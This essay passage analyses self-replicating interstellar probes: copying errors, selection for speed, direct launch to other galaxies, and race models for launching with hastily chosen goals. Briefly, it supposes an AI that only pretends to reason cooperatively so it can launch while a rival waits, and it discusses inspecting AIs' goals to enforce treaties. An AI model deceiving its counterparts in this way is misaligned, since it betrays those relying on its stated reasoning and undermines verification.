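The comparison with probes fails in two ways. First, the experimenters had switched off one of the bacteria's DNA repair systems to raise the mutation rate. Probe makers would do the opposite, and a blueprint with good error correction would gain practically no mutations in 1,650 generations. Second, a bacterium at the edge blocks the cells behind it, whereas a fast probe can fly past a slower lineage and settle the stars beyond. Selection for speed should therefore work better among probes than on an agar plate. The bacteria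 are a closer match for the probes in Kowald's model, whose machinery gets worse with every copy.

### Expanding first and pursuing other goals later

Even if only the fastest lineages stay at the frontier, they can have goals other than speed. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that probes meant to create happy lives could spread almost exactly as fast as probes meant only to spread. They would behave like pure expanders until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then use their resources for their makers' goals. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates this reply to September 2012.

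Carrying goals other than speed would barely slow a probe. A probe already needs an AI, maps of the sky and a huge technical library, so instructions for later might add only a billionth to its data. Because most of its mass is not data storage, the instructions might reduce its speed by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, a probe carrying them would fall 0.01 light-years behind one built only to expand. The instructions could even be just a rule to obey orders that follow behind the frontier.

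Because the first to arrive wins, even a small lag could matter. At nearly the speed of light, a lag of 0.01 light-years is a delay of less than four days. Variations in the route, dust impacts and the spacing of stars would affect arrival times far more, so chance would decide who came first. A penalty of a millionth would be much more serious, because the patient probes would arrive 10,000 years late, long enough for their rivals to settle a large part of a galaxy.

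These penalties are illustrative guesses. A year of testing before launch would delay the patient lineage about a hundred times as much as losing a trillionth of its speed over 10 billion light-years. On these figures, a lineage with good goals would fall behind mostly because of the time it takes to get them right, and very little because of carrying them.

Selection for speed can act only over a limited distance, because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. Sandberg puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. In an endless universe, the pure expanders would eventually surround any slower rivals. Even a speed difference of one part in a trillion would open a gap of a trillion light-years after a trillion trillion light-years of travel.

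The same limit gives the patient lineage less reason to race as time goes on. Early on, burning a star's resources to speed up the frontier can gain many new galaxies. As the reachable universe fills up, burning the same amount gains fewer, and at the last galaxies it gains none. A lineage that cares about more than expansion can stop well before then and keep its remaining resources.

Hanson agreed that this could work if the lineage first competed as hard as everyone else and used an oasis for its own ends only once the frontier was too far away for that oasis to affect the race, but he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that engineers can program self-control into a probe, which is easier than finding a human with that much patience. This is convincing only if the program survives the trip, which depends entirely on accurate copying, because a lineage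 gains no competitive advantage by keeping an instruction it will not use for billions of years.

Hanson had already allowed for something similar: a lineage can occasionally leave a few colonists behind without losing much speed, and competition selects against this only weakly. Those colonists can develop their oasis, send probes to empty ones nearby and defend the whole area against latecomers. The race would decide which lineages got to leave colonists behind. But most settled space lies far behind the frontier, and what happens there would depend on goals that the race had hardly affected.

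Other commenters on Shulman's argument were less confident. One worried about mutants that lose the good goals and spread more successfully. During the race, such a mutant would gain only about a trillionth in speed. It would become more dangerous later, when it kept expanding after the patient probes had stopped. Whether it could then take their stars depends on how well they could defend them, which the same commenter also worried about. If defence took a lot of resources, both sides might have to put everything into weapons, leaving little for happy lives.

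Hanson assumes that defence takes few resources, because even a moderately developed colony has far more on the spot than an attacker can send between stars. Sandberg adds that defenders able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy their own resources, so an invader would gain nothing. This threat would not stop a lineage more intent on eliminating its rivals than on taking their resources. Hanson also warns that long-range weapons might be able to destroy an oasis with few resources, even where capturing it would take too many.

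Another doubt was whether people would send happiness to distant galaxies when they would gain nothing from it themselves. One reply was that a launch takes a huge mobilisation of resources, which a machine that only copies itself is unlikely to inspire. Builders are more likely to fund probes that promise something they value. But this makes careful goals likely only if builders need wide support. As probes become cheaper, a small group could launch one without persuading anyone else.

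### How much a race would burn

A patient lineage that has to match everything its rivals do may keep its share of the universe and still lose most of what it wanted. *The strategy-stealing assumption* defines the idea that a group with good goals can match whatever a group with bad goals and similar resources can do to influence the distant future. If that is true, the good group should end up with a share of the universe in proportion to its resources. People recently debated online whether this still helps when the competition destroys resources.

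One participant offered a simple model. Two rivals each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. They can burn what they own to win a larger part of the new galaxy, and each one's part is proportional to what it burns. If *a* and *b* are the amounts burned, the first rival ends up with:

(0.5 − *a*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives *b* / (*a* + *b*)² = 1. Because the rivals are alike, *a* and *b* are equal, so both are 0.25. Each rival burns half of what it owns, they split the new galaxy evenly, and each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it without a race, each would have finished with a whole galaxy.

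The loss grows with the number of rivals. If *n* rivals share the first galaxy equally, then by the same calculation each burns a fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of its holdings, or 90% with ten rivals. But the result also depends on how much extra burning helps. In the model with two rivals, one that burns ten times as much as the other wins 91% of the new galaxy. If each rival's part were instead proportional to the tenth root of what it burns, burning ten times as much would win only 56%, and the two rivals would each burn just 5% of their holdings.

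Physics suggests that extra burning helps rather little with speed. Sandberg considers a civilisation that turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. The probes reach a speed of √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light:

| Share of resources burned for energy | Speed (share of light speed) | Time to travel 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
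| 50% | 86.6% | 115,500 years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 100,500 years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 100,005 years |

Increasing probe speed from 90% to 99% of the speed of light saves only about 500 years and leaves a tenth as much material for probes. Dust impacts also become more destructive at very high speeds, making those speeds even less attractive. Sandberg notes that once both sides reach the practical speed limit, neither has an advantage.

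The total need not be large either. Suppose the makers send a 500-tonne payload to each of 10¹¹ stars at 99.5% of the speed of light. By Sandberg's formulas, with perfect engines and enough fuel to brake on arrival, the whole fleet would use about 10¹⁹ kilograms of matter, roughly one part in 600,000 of the Earth's mass. Real engines would need far more, but the total could grow many times over before it approached a galaxy's resources.

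Another participant in the exchange had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources. After looking into the question, this participant put the chance at about 30%, partly because Hanson's papers never estimate how much would be lost. A race might use up most of the starlight emitted while it lasted and still waste less than a millionth of the galaxy's resources. In 100,000 years, a star like the Sun emits about a hundred-thousandth of its lifetime's light. The participant also thought probes could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which would leave few generations for selection to act on.

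The defender of the two-rival model replied that rivals who could not fly any faster could send more ships, including warships. They might also use small black holes to convert a star's mass into energy faster than the star would radiate it. And if no probe could fly directly to the farthest galaxies, colonies along the way would keep finding new targets worth burning resources to reach. These replies don't settle how large the loss would be. They also shift the danger from faster engines to larger fleets, where ten times the resources may well produce ten times the force.

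The same defender gave another reason why a careful group might lose even with equal resources. Suppose two rivals, A and B, want to control a region, and a fight has a 40% chance of destroying it. A values its own win at 3, a win by B at 2 and destruction at 0. B values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. A can surrender, wait, or attack with a 60% chance of winning. If A waits, B has the same choices. If B also waits, each has a 50% chance of winning.

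B would attack, because a 60% chance of victory is worth 1.8 to it and an even chance only 1.5. A can predict this, so waiting is worth 1.2 to A, compared with 1.8 for attacking and 2 for surrendering. A gives up the region without a fight because it cares what happens to the region even when it loses.

A patient lineage could copy a pure expander's engines and launch schedule, but copying this indifference would mean giving up the goals it was trying to protect. However, the model requires that B can launch an attack that is likely to succeed. If defence takes as few resources as Hanson assumes, B's threat against a settled star is weak, and the disadvantage is mostly limited to stars that nobody has reached yet.

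## How many copying steps settlement needs

Mutation, wear and selection all work through repeated copying, so their effect depends on how many copying steps separate the seed probe from its most distant descendants. A lineage needs enough steps to produce a probe for every star and to cover the distance. If the number of probes triples with each step, there are enough for the galaxy after 24 steps. But crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in 24 steps would take hops of more than 4,000 light-years. When hops are short, the number of steps depends on the distance, however many probes each site launches.

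### Hopping between neighbouring stars

Kowald's probes travel five light-years at a time, so they would need about 20,000 copying steps to cross the galaxy. Five light-years is close to the shortest range that could work. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, use a density of 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year for the Sun's neighbourhood. At that density, a typical star has about one other star within five light-years and about ten within ten light-years. A colony with no star in range would have to wait for one to drift past, which takes about 55,000 years on average by their formula. Such a gap would slow the expansion but not stop it.

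Barlow proposes hops of up to 100 light-years, which cut the number of steps to about 1,000. The home system's limited resources would keep the first hops to 10 or 20 light-years. Each early colony would launch 1,000 to 10,000 probes, and together the colonies could reach all of the roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth. Longer hops also save time. At 1% of the speed of light, with 1,000 years at each stop to build the next probes, crossing the galaxy takes 30 million years in five-light-year hops and 11 million in 100-light-year hops. Barlow limits hops to the distance a probe can fly with a 90% chance of arriving.

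### Launching at every galaxy at once

Armstrong and Sandberg propose far longer flights. A probe coasts for most of its journey, so apart from the risk of collisions, a distant galaxy is as easy to reach as a near one and only takes longer. Their plan has four stages:

1. Robots dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and generators in orbit around the Sun.
2. The swarm powers electromagnetic guns or lasers, which launch probes at every reachable galaxy.
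3. Each probe brakes when it arrives, lands on a planet or asteroid and starts to replicate.
4. Its copies build another swarm and launch probes at every star in that galaxy.

A probe at a distant star is then only two copying steps from home.

The first stage relies on exponential growth. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power the mining of material for more collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit, and then adds its power to the mining. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

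Armstrong and Sandberg base their 30-gram replicator on living things: an acorn of one gram can build an oak tree, which makes more acorns. The rest of the launch mass is mostly fuel for braking:

| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
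| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The times are calculated for a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and launchers that waste half of that power. Probes without a braking rocket would depend on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works best for the most distant galaxies.

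Some routes need another copying step. Space inside the Milky Way contains much more dust than the space between galaxies, so launching straight from the Sun may be impossible at these speeds. In that case, Armstrong and Sandberg would add staging points several thousand light-years outside the galaxy. Sandberg also finds that at half the speed of light, stopping every billion years to accelerate again lets a lineage travel 86% farther and reach more than six times as many galaxies. Each stop adds a copying step if the lineage builds a new probe there, but the total is still tiny compared with 20,000.

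### Dust, rockets and the 30-gram replicator

Armstrong and Sandberg name the density of dust and the efficiency of the rockets as the most vulnerable parts of their design. The number of probes they must launch for one to arrive is:

*R* = e^(*dAρ*)

Here *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and *ρ* is the number of dangerous dust particles per unit of volume. For a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre, travelling to the most distant galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, *R* is about 31, which the paper rounds up to 40. Twice as much dust would raise *R* to about 940, and ten times as much to about 700 trillion.

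Their formula suggests that with ten times the dust, 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough to reach a tenth of the original distance, a region that contains about four million galaxies. This is a milder result than their warning that so much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda.

Rocket efficiency has a similar effect because a braking rocket must also slow the fuel it has not yet burned. A fission rocket able to stop 30 grams from 99% of the speed of light would need a launch mass greater than Jupiter's. If fusion rockets were half as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the launch mass would rise from about 14 tonnes to 3,000 tonnes, and the six hours would become about 50 days. This would set back a civilization that had already built the swarm, but would not stop it.

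The replicator's mass may be a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg take Freitas's 500 tonnes as an upper limit, and powering the launches with a replicator that heavy would take between 754 and 11,400 years. The plan also depends on automated industry that nobody has built. A commenter on the online post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* finds the 31-year schedule for Mercury implausible and points out that most of the necessary technologies do not yet exist.

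### The same error rate in both plans

The table compares the plans using the earlier formula for the share of unaltered probes, (1 − *u*)^*g*, with Freitas's error rate of *u* = 10⁻⁶ per copying step. The last column gives the largest loss of machine function per copy that would keep Kowald's factories above 10%, the level at which they stop working.

| Plan | Copying steps | Altered probes at the greatest depth | Largest tolerable loss per copy |
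|---|---|---|---|
| Hops of 5 light-years | 20,000 | 2% | 0.01% |
| Hops of 100 light-years | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Direct launch | 3 | 0.0003% | 53% |

Direct launch has a much larger advantage for machinery than for data. With seven copies of a petabyte blueprint and daily scrubbing, practically every probe's data would be unaltered even after 20,000 copying steps. Kowald's probes, however, lose 5% of their performance per copy and break down after about 45 generations. After three generations, they would still work at 86% of their original level.

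The number of new alterations depends on the total number of copies, so taking fewer steps does not reduce it. With about one copy per star, as Wiley estimates, direct launch and hopping each produce about 100,000 alterations per galaxy. With direct launch, nearly all the copies are made for the final flight to a star, and a probe altered at that stage has no descendants unless it breaks the plan and keeps replicating. With hopping, by contrast, many of the altered probes have thousands of generations of descendants.

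The exception is an error in the probe that founds a galaxy's settlement. At this error rate, about 4,100 of the 4.13 billion galaxies would receive an altered founder, and each would pass its alteration to every star in its galaxy. But the makers build all the founders at home and can inspect them before launch, which they can't do with the 10,000th probe in a chain of hops.

Armstrong and Sandberg's count of two or three steps also leaves out the copying inside each star system. At the density they plan for the swarm's mirrors, a square kilometre of panels would weigh about 3,900 tonnes. To build that much equipment, a 30-gram replicator would need to double its mass 27 times. If it grew by making whole copies of itself, each built with the previous copy's tools, its machinery would go through 27 copying steps at the first star and another 27 at the next. Kowald's line would fail before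 finishing those 54 steps. The data would not need to pass through the same chain, since every new machine could read the original blueprint. But for machinery, direct launch avoids Kowald's problem only if the replicators can check their tools as they grow.

### Little time for selection

Selection needs many generations to make a slightly advantageous variation common. Suppose one probe in a million has a variation that lets it found 1% more colonies per generation than the others. After three generations, such probes are still about one in a million. They make up about 2% of the lineage after 1,000 generations and more than 99% after 2,000.

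Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan largely avoids Hanson's race, in which competition selects for colonists who care only about speed. Hanson's model assumes short hops and therefore many generations. Their plan puts only two steps between the original culture and its farthest colony, so they expect less pressure to waste resources and a better chance that all the colonies keep the same motives.

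Competition could still bring the extra steps back. *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, another online post, argues that inert probes waste their long flights. A rival's probes could collect matter on the way, replicate as they flew and arrive across a galaxy at once. Even if the rival's probes set out 10,000 years later at the same speed, the inert probe's descendants would have spread no more than 10,000 light-years from its landing site when they arrived, leaving the rival most of a galaxy as large as the Milky Way. The rival's probes would also have copied themselves many times on the way, perhaps with a society on board that kept changing its designs and plans.

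Commenters on the post doubted such probes would be faster. To use matter it passes, a probe must either stop or accelerate the matter to its own speed, and both take huge amounts of energy. Flying at 99.9% of the speed of light instead of 99% saves less than 1% of the travel time, which a slightly longer route to reach fuel would cancel out. If they are right, direct launch remains the better plan even in a race. One commenter thought a single power in control would choose direct launch, while rivals would burn most of the available resources competing at the frontier. The post's author replied that even coordinated settlers might choose another method.

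### What one seed error can reach

A seed error reaches every descendant in either plan, but it matters more relative to copying errors when there are few steps. Suppose a seed probe has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that a year of testing would catch. With 20,000 hops and a *u* of 10⁻⁶, a probe at the far edge of the galaxy has a 2% chance of carrying a copying error, so the makers have good reason to improve copying as well as testing. With three steps, that chance falls to 0.0003%. The seed error is then more than 3,000 times as likely as a copying error, so almost all of the makers' reliability effort should go into testing the seed.

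A large fan-out also removes the chance to learn from early colonies. Barlow's first probes would visit between 10 and 100 nearby stars and report back, with a delay of 40 years or less. If their rule for protecting inhabited worlds covered only life like Earth's, the makers might discover the mistake while there were still few probes. In the direct plan, all the probes could leave within hours. Their first reports from another galaxy would take millions of years to arrive, long after probes with the same flawed rule had left for billions of other galaxies.

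A cap on generations would not help either. A hopping lineage limited to three generations stops close to home. With direct launch, the same cap would prevent runaway replication but would still let the faulty rule reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, assuming 10¹¹ stars per galaxy.

### Whether a rushed launcher could afford it

Today's energy supply is too small to launch probes at every galaxy. Ellery puts humanity's power output at about 20 trillion watts. Launching one 15-tonne fusion probe at 80% of the speed of light would use nearly three years of that output, and the full plan needs 1.5 billion such probes. Anyone in a hurry would first have to build the Dyson swarm, which takes 31 years even on Armstrong and Sandberg's optimistic schedule. They could test the replicator during that time, so a year of testing would delay the launch only if the replicator was the last thing they finished.

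A power that could not wait would probably send probes that hop from star to star. Freitas's probe carries its own fuel and needs no swarm, but it takes centuries to make its first copy after reaching Barnard's star. In that time, a careful rival could build a swarm, test its replicator thoroughly and still be the first to launch probes at every galaxy. Rushing out a crude probe would therefore gain little more than the nearest star.

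That calculation changes if the hasty power's probe is good enough to build a swarm of its own. Sandberg shows why it might build one, using a race to a target 200 light-years away. One group starts with 80% of a solar system's resources, flies directly at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group could reach only 55% of the speed of light and would need 361 years to fly directly. If it first settles nearby space and uses the resources there to launch a faster probe, it arrives after 214 years. The extra stop adds only a step or two to the lineage, so a power that began by settling nearby space could still spread its seed error to other galaxies by direct launch.

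A power that already has both a swarm and a light replicator is the most able to spread a mistake widely. If its rival is also close to finishing a swarm, that power may launch before completing its tests, and six hours later probes carrying a faulty rule could be on their way to hundreds of millions of galaxies.

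## The view that a race fixes the wrong goals before launch

A power that is ready to launch probes at other galaxies still has to decide what they should do when they arrive. Some people argue that a race would leave too little time for this decision, so the probes would carry goals that their makers would reject after more thought. Such goals would be a seed error even if the software had no bugs and every copy was exact.

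Kowald's designers hurry because they care little about what happens long after they die. A race can also hurry people who care a lot about the distant future, because each side fears that waiting will leave most of it to a rival.

### Engines may be easier than ethics

One participant in an online discussion about who will decide the future of space put the argument roughly like this:

1. No probe can fly faster than light, and engineers may learn to build probes that come close to that limit. After that, more work on speed gains almost nothing.
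2. Deciding what to do with billions of galaxies is a philosophical problem, and solving it will probably take longer than building the probes.
3. In a race, each power has to launch as soon as its fastest probes are ready, because waiting means losing.
4. The probes therefore leave with whatever goals their makers hold at that moment.

Testing alone would not solve this. A year of tests might reveal that the rule about inhabited worlds overlooks life unlike Earth's, but not whether a planet of microbes deserves protection, or whether probes may mine it after recording every species. Even a mathematical proof can show only that the code matches a specification, and someone still has to decide what the specification should require.

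A race also uses up computing power that could help competitors decide on their goals. If a competitor uses 99% of its computers to try to win, a study of its goals that would take one year on all of them will take a century on the remaining 1%.

The participant was unsure how much the rushed goals would differ from those the makers would choose after long reflection. If many different futures are almost equally good, the rush does little harm. But a good future may depend on getting some particular thing right, such as which beings can suffer. In that case, a single probe with the right goals could be worth more to the makers than a trillion with rushed goals.

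### Whether racers could still choose well

Makers advanced enough to build these probes would probably have very capable AI advisers who could help them choose the probes' goals. An objector in the discussion thought the makers would need to be extremely rushed to choose badly with that much help. Another participant replied that an AI might surpass people at almost everything and still be poor at philosophy. This is plausible because engineers can train an AI on the results of engine tests, but they have no agreed set of right answers about the value of microbes to train it on. Advisers should do better on factual questions, such as how a particular kind of mind works. Their advice helps only if leaders ask for it and listen. The participant who replied expected leaders to think about these questions a good deal by ordinary standards, but far less than the stakes justify.

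Another objection is that slightly faster probes, launched a few years later, would overtake the rushed ones. The participant answered that the rushed probes would already fly as fast as physics allows. For distant galaxies, this answer works only if the two fleets fly at almost exactly the same speed, because over a billion light-years, flying one part in a billion faster makes up for a year's delay. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the radius of the region that humanity could still affect at 16.5 billion light-years, so 99.98% of that region's volume is more than a billion light-years away. Over shorter distances, the later probes would need a larger speed advantage to catch up.

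A year can matter even more before anyone launches. Carl Shulman has described robotic industry that doubles 12 times in a year. With a one-year head start, such an industry would be 4,096 times as large as a rival's, and its machines could occupy the Moon and the asteroids. The rival might never get enough material to build a swarm. A power that fears this would do better to test its goals while its industry grows than to stop growing for a year to test them.

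If AIs led the rival powers, they might avoid racing. An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were also choosing for every other agent that reasons the same way. Two such AIs would each see that if it decided to race, the other would too, so both would wait. This requires each AI to know how the other reasons. An AI that only pretended to reason this way could launch while the other waited.

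A power could also launch probes that claimed stars and waited for orders, but this works only if the makers can still reach and correct the probes after launch. If they can't, a hasty choice lasts as long as the probes can hold the stars they have claimed.

### Why the first settlement might last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that settling space could make the effects of this century's choices last almost indefinitely. A common objection is that history never stops changing, so the effects of any choice eventually fade. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always ends up in one slot.

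Political systems have changed because rulers died, new inventions upset the balance of power and rivals conquered their territory. MacAskill thinks that advanced AI could remove all these causes. Digital rulers need not age, and technology will stop upsetting the balance of power once a civilisation has made every important discovery. Conquest would stop too if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack.

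The first division of the stars would then matter a great deal. If anyone can keep what they reach first, the groups with the most power at the time would gain a permanent advantage. An auction would favour whoever was richest. Even a division based on moral principles could go wrong if the principles were mistaken. Owners might later trade or give away some star systems, but they would start from their original shares.

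MacAskill thinks this moment could come surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up its own improvement and technology advances very quickly. Like Armstrong and Sandberg, he estimates that launching small spacecraft at other stars and galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, though someone would first have to build the swarm.

The argument depends heavily on stars being easy to defend, which makes arriving early valuable and early mistakes permanent. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, and that attackers eventually overcame both. If something similar happened between the stars, a hasty launch would win less, and a wiser lineage could replace a rushed one, although a worse lineage could also replace a good one.

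### A model of racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how much safety rivals would give up to finish first. They designed the model for AI developers but say it can apply to other technology races with a large prize for the winner. They do not discuss probes, so applying the model to a launch race extends their work.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *k* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It succeeds with probability *k* and otherwise causes a disaster. In a launch race, capability would be how quickly a power can build its probes, safety would be how much checking it does, and a disaster would be a launch with the wrong goals.

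Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

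- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *ke*, so the gain is *εke*/*μ*.
- Its chance of disaster rises by *ε* if it wins. It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the loss is *ε*/*n*.

The two balance when:

*k* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and a *μ* of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. The table gives the results of the formulas for two bitter enemies under three assumptions about what they know:

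| Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (enmity 1) gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. The leader's room for caution, which is the basis of one objection to the rushed-goals argument, is therefore proportional to its lead.

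Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. With a *μ* of 1, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 50% to zero when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and from 67% to 42% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls less, from 67% to 56%, so it can be safer for less hostile teams to share this information than to keep it private.

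More teams usually increase the danger. With five bitter enemies and a *μ* of 2, the risk is at least 60% no matter what the teams know. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

Secrecy would be difficult in a launch race, because a swarm around the Sun would be visible throughout the Solar System. Rivals could hide their software more easily than their industry, so each might know who could launch first but not how well the others had checked their probes' goals.

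A launch race also differs from the model in that it can have more than one winner. The power that launches second may still get some of the stars, which makes cutting corners less tempting, as lower enmity does in the model. But the second power's probes may have the wrong goals too. If two rushed launches each have an independent 50% chance of carrying the wrong goals, there is a 75% chance that at least one does and a 25% chance that both do.

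The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Makers who were too confident about their goals would take more risk than they meant to, even if no rival were close.

AI developers already disagree about how cautious a company can be on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Nathan Calvin's criticism of the AI company Anthropic. One complaint was that a new version of the company's safety policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The model predicts that competitors will struggle to keep such commitments, but this exchange does not show that competition caused the change.

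### What a year of waiting costs

To find the best time to launch, let *p*(*d*) be the chance that the goals are right after *d* years of checking and reflection. Let *s*(*d*) be the share of the reachable universe that the makers can still obtain if they launch then. If the wrong goals are worth nothing, the expected value of launching after *d* years is:

*V*(*d*) = *p*(*d*) × *s*(*d*)

At the best launch date, the derivative *p*′*s* + *ps*′ is zero, so:

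*p*′/*p* = −*s*′/*s*

The makers should therefore keep checking as long as another year raises the chance that the goals are right by a larger proportion than it lowers the obtainable share.

Without rivals, the share falls very slowly. Ord calculates that cosmic expansion puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, from a total of about 20 billion, or about one part in 5 billion. The loss reaches about 1% after 50 million years and 20% after a billion. These proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard theory that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, and Ord says the limits would need a new analysis if that theory is wrong.

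If the makers waited a year, the total loss would be about three parts in 10 billion, including the fuel that stars burn in that time.

These losses are tiny compared with what checking might achieve. If a year of tests raises the chance that the probes have the right goals from 99% to 100%, the gain is about 50 million times as large as the loss of galaxies. More generally, Ord argues that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it improves what a civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

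The makers need not wait millions of years, because checking eventually stops helping. Suppose the chance that the probes have the right goals starts at 50% and approaches 90%, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 10 years. With Ord's rate of loss, the best time to launch is after about 190 years. If the makers learn a hundred times more slowly, the best time is after about 14,600 years, by which time they have lost only three millionths of the reachable universe.

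The risk of self-destruction could matter far more than cosmic expansion. If the civilisation has a one in 10,000 chance each year of destroying itself before it can launch, the expected loss from a year of waiting is about 500,000 times as large as in Ord's calculation. The best delays in the two examples drop to about 60 years and 1,600 years. A civilisation likely to destroy itself soon therefore has a reason to hurry even without a rival, but one that can make itself safe has plenty of time to think.

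A power loses much more by waiting if it has a close rival. Suppose it could launch now and take everything, but a rival will be ready in a year. If it waits that year, the two launch together and each gets half. It then loses half the universe, instead of the one part in 5 billion it would lose without a rival. To make up for this, a year of checking would have to double the chance that the goals are right, which is impossible if that chance is already above 50%.

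The table shows a power that could raise its chance of having the right goals from 60% to 90% by waiting. The value of the whole reachable universe under the right goals is 1.

| Assumption | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| A rival takes half, which is worth nothing to this power | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A rival takes half, which is worth half as much as if this power had settled it well | 0.60 | 0.70 |
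| A rival takes half, which is worth nothing, and wrong goals do as much harm as right goals do good | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Launching now is better in only one of these cases. The power should wait if it thinks the rival's half would be worth more than 30% of what the power could achieve there itself. That value depends on how similar the two sides' goals are and how carefully the rival has checked its own.

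The last row matters because the formula *p* × *s* gives the wrong goals a value of zero, while a lineage that destroyed inhabited worlds or created suffering would be worse than an empty galaxy. The possibility of harm makes checking more valuable, but it also gives a careful power a reason to keep a reckless rival from taking half the stars.

The chance of choosing the right goals without long reflection matters just as much. If only a very particular set of goals would lead to a good future, hurried makers might have a one in a million chance of choosing it. If long reflection could raise this to 50%, they should wait unless they would lose more than 99.9998% of the universe by doing so.

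The assumption that a year's delay would halve what the makers stand to gain is severe. It fits a race for nearby stars, or one in which an early launch stops the rival from launching. For most distant galaxies, tiny differences in probe speed would matter more than who left first. The makers might therefore send a few probes to secure nearby systems while they keep checking the goals of the probes meant for other galaxies. But the nearby probes would still need goals safe enough to launch with.

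### Agreeing to wait

Two equal powers can both end up worse off by racing. Suppose each can launch probes now with a 60% chance that they have the right goals, or wait a year for a 90% chance. If both launch now, each gets half the universe, with an expected value of 0.30. If both wait, each half is worth 0.45. If only one waits, the other takes everything, worth 0.60. When neither side values what the other achieves, each does better by launching now, whatever the other does, so both get 0.30 instead of 0.45.

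An agreement to wait would make them both better off. MacAskill proposes such a delay in the essay that follows *Persistent Path-Dependence*. By Ord's figures, if everyone waited a century, they would lose about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe. Such an agreement would be hard to maintain, because a single power that broke it could gain a great deal.

Forethought describes a way to enforce such treaties. Two countries could agree to include upholding the treaty among the goals of all their military and law-enforcement AIs, and each could inspect the other's systems to confirm this. A launch ban would also have to cover the AIs that run the mines and launchers. Inspectors would need to understand an AI's internal workings well enough to identify its goals, which MacAskill thinks future research may make possible. But the powers want the delay partly because they cannot yet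 check the goals of their own probes. Until they can, they would have to rely on watching factories and launch sites.

Inspections also give each side more information about the other's progress. In the model of racing teams, this usually makes things worse between bitter enemies. The risk is worth taking if inspections keep the agreement in force, but if the agreement collapses, both sides will know how close the race is.

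The delay could also benefit whoever controls the launch sites. MacAskill warns that a government that can keep power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. A century of waiting under a dictator would probably barely improve the probes' goals, because a dictator doesn't have to listen to opposing arguments. Waiting raises *p* only if people are free to debate what the probes should do and their leaders are willing to change their minds.

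### What checks can show about an AI's goals today

The case for waiting also depends on whether the makers can tell good goals from bad ones. The closest evidence comes from attempts to test whether current AI models are misaligned, meaning that they have goals or behavior their developers did not intend.

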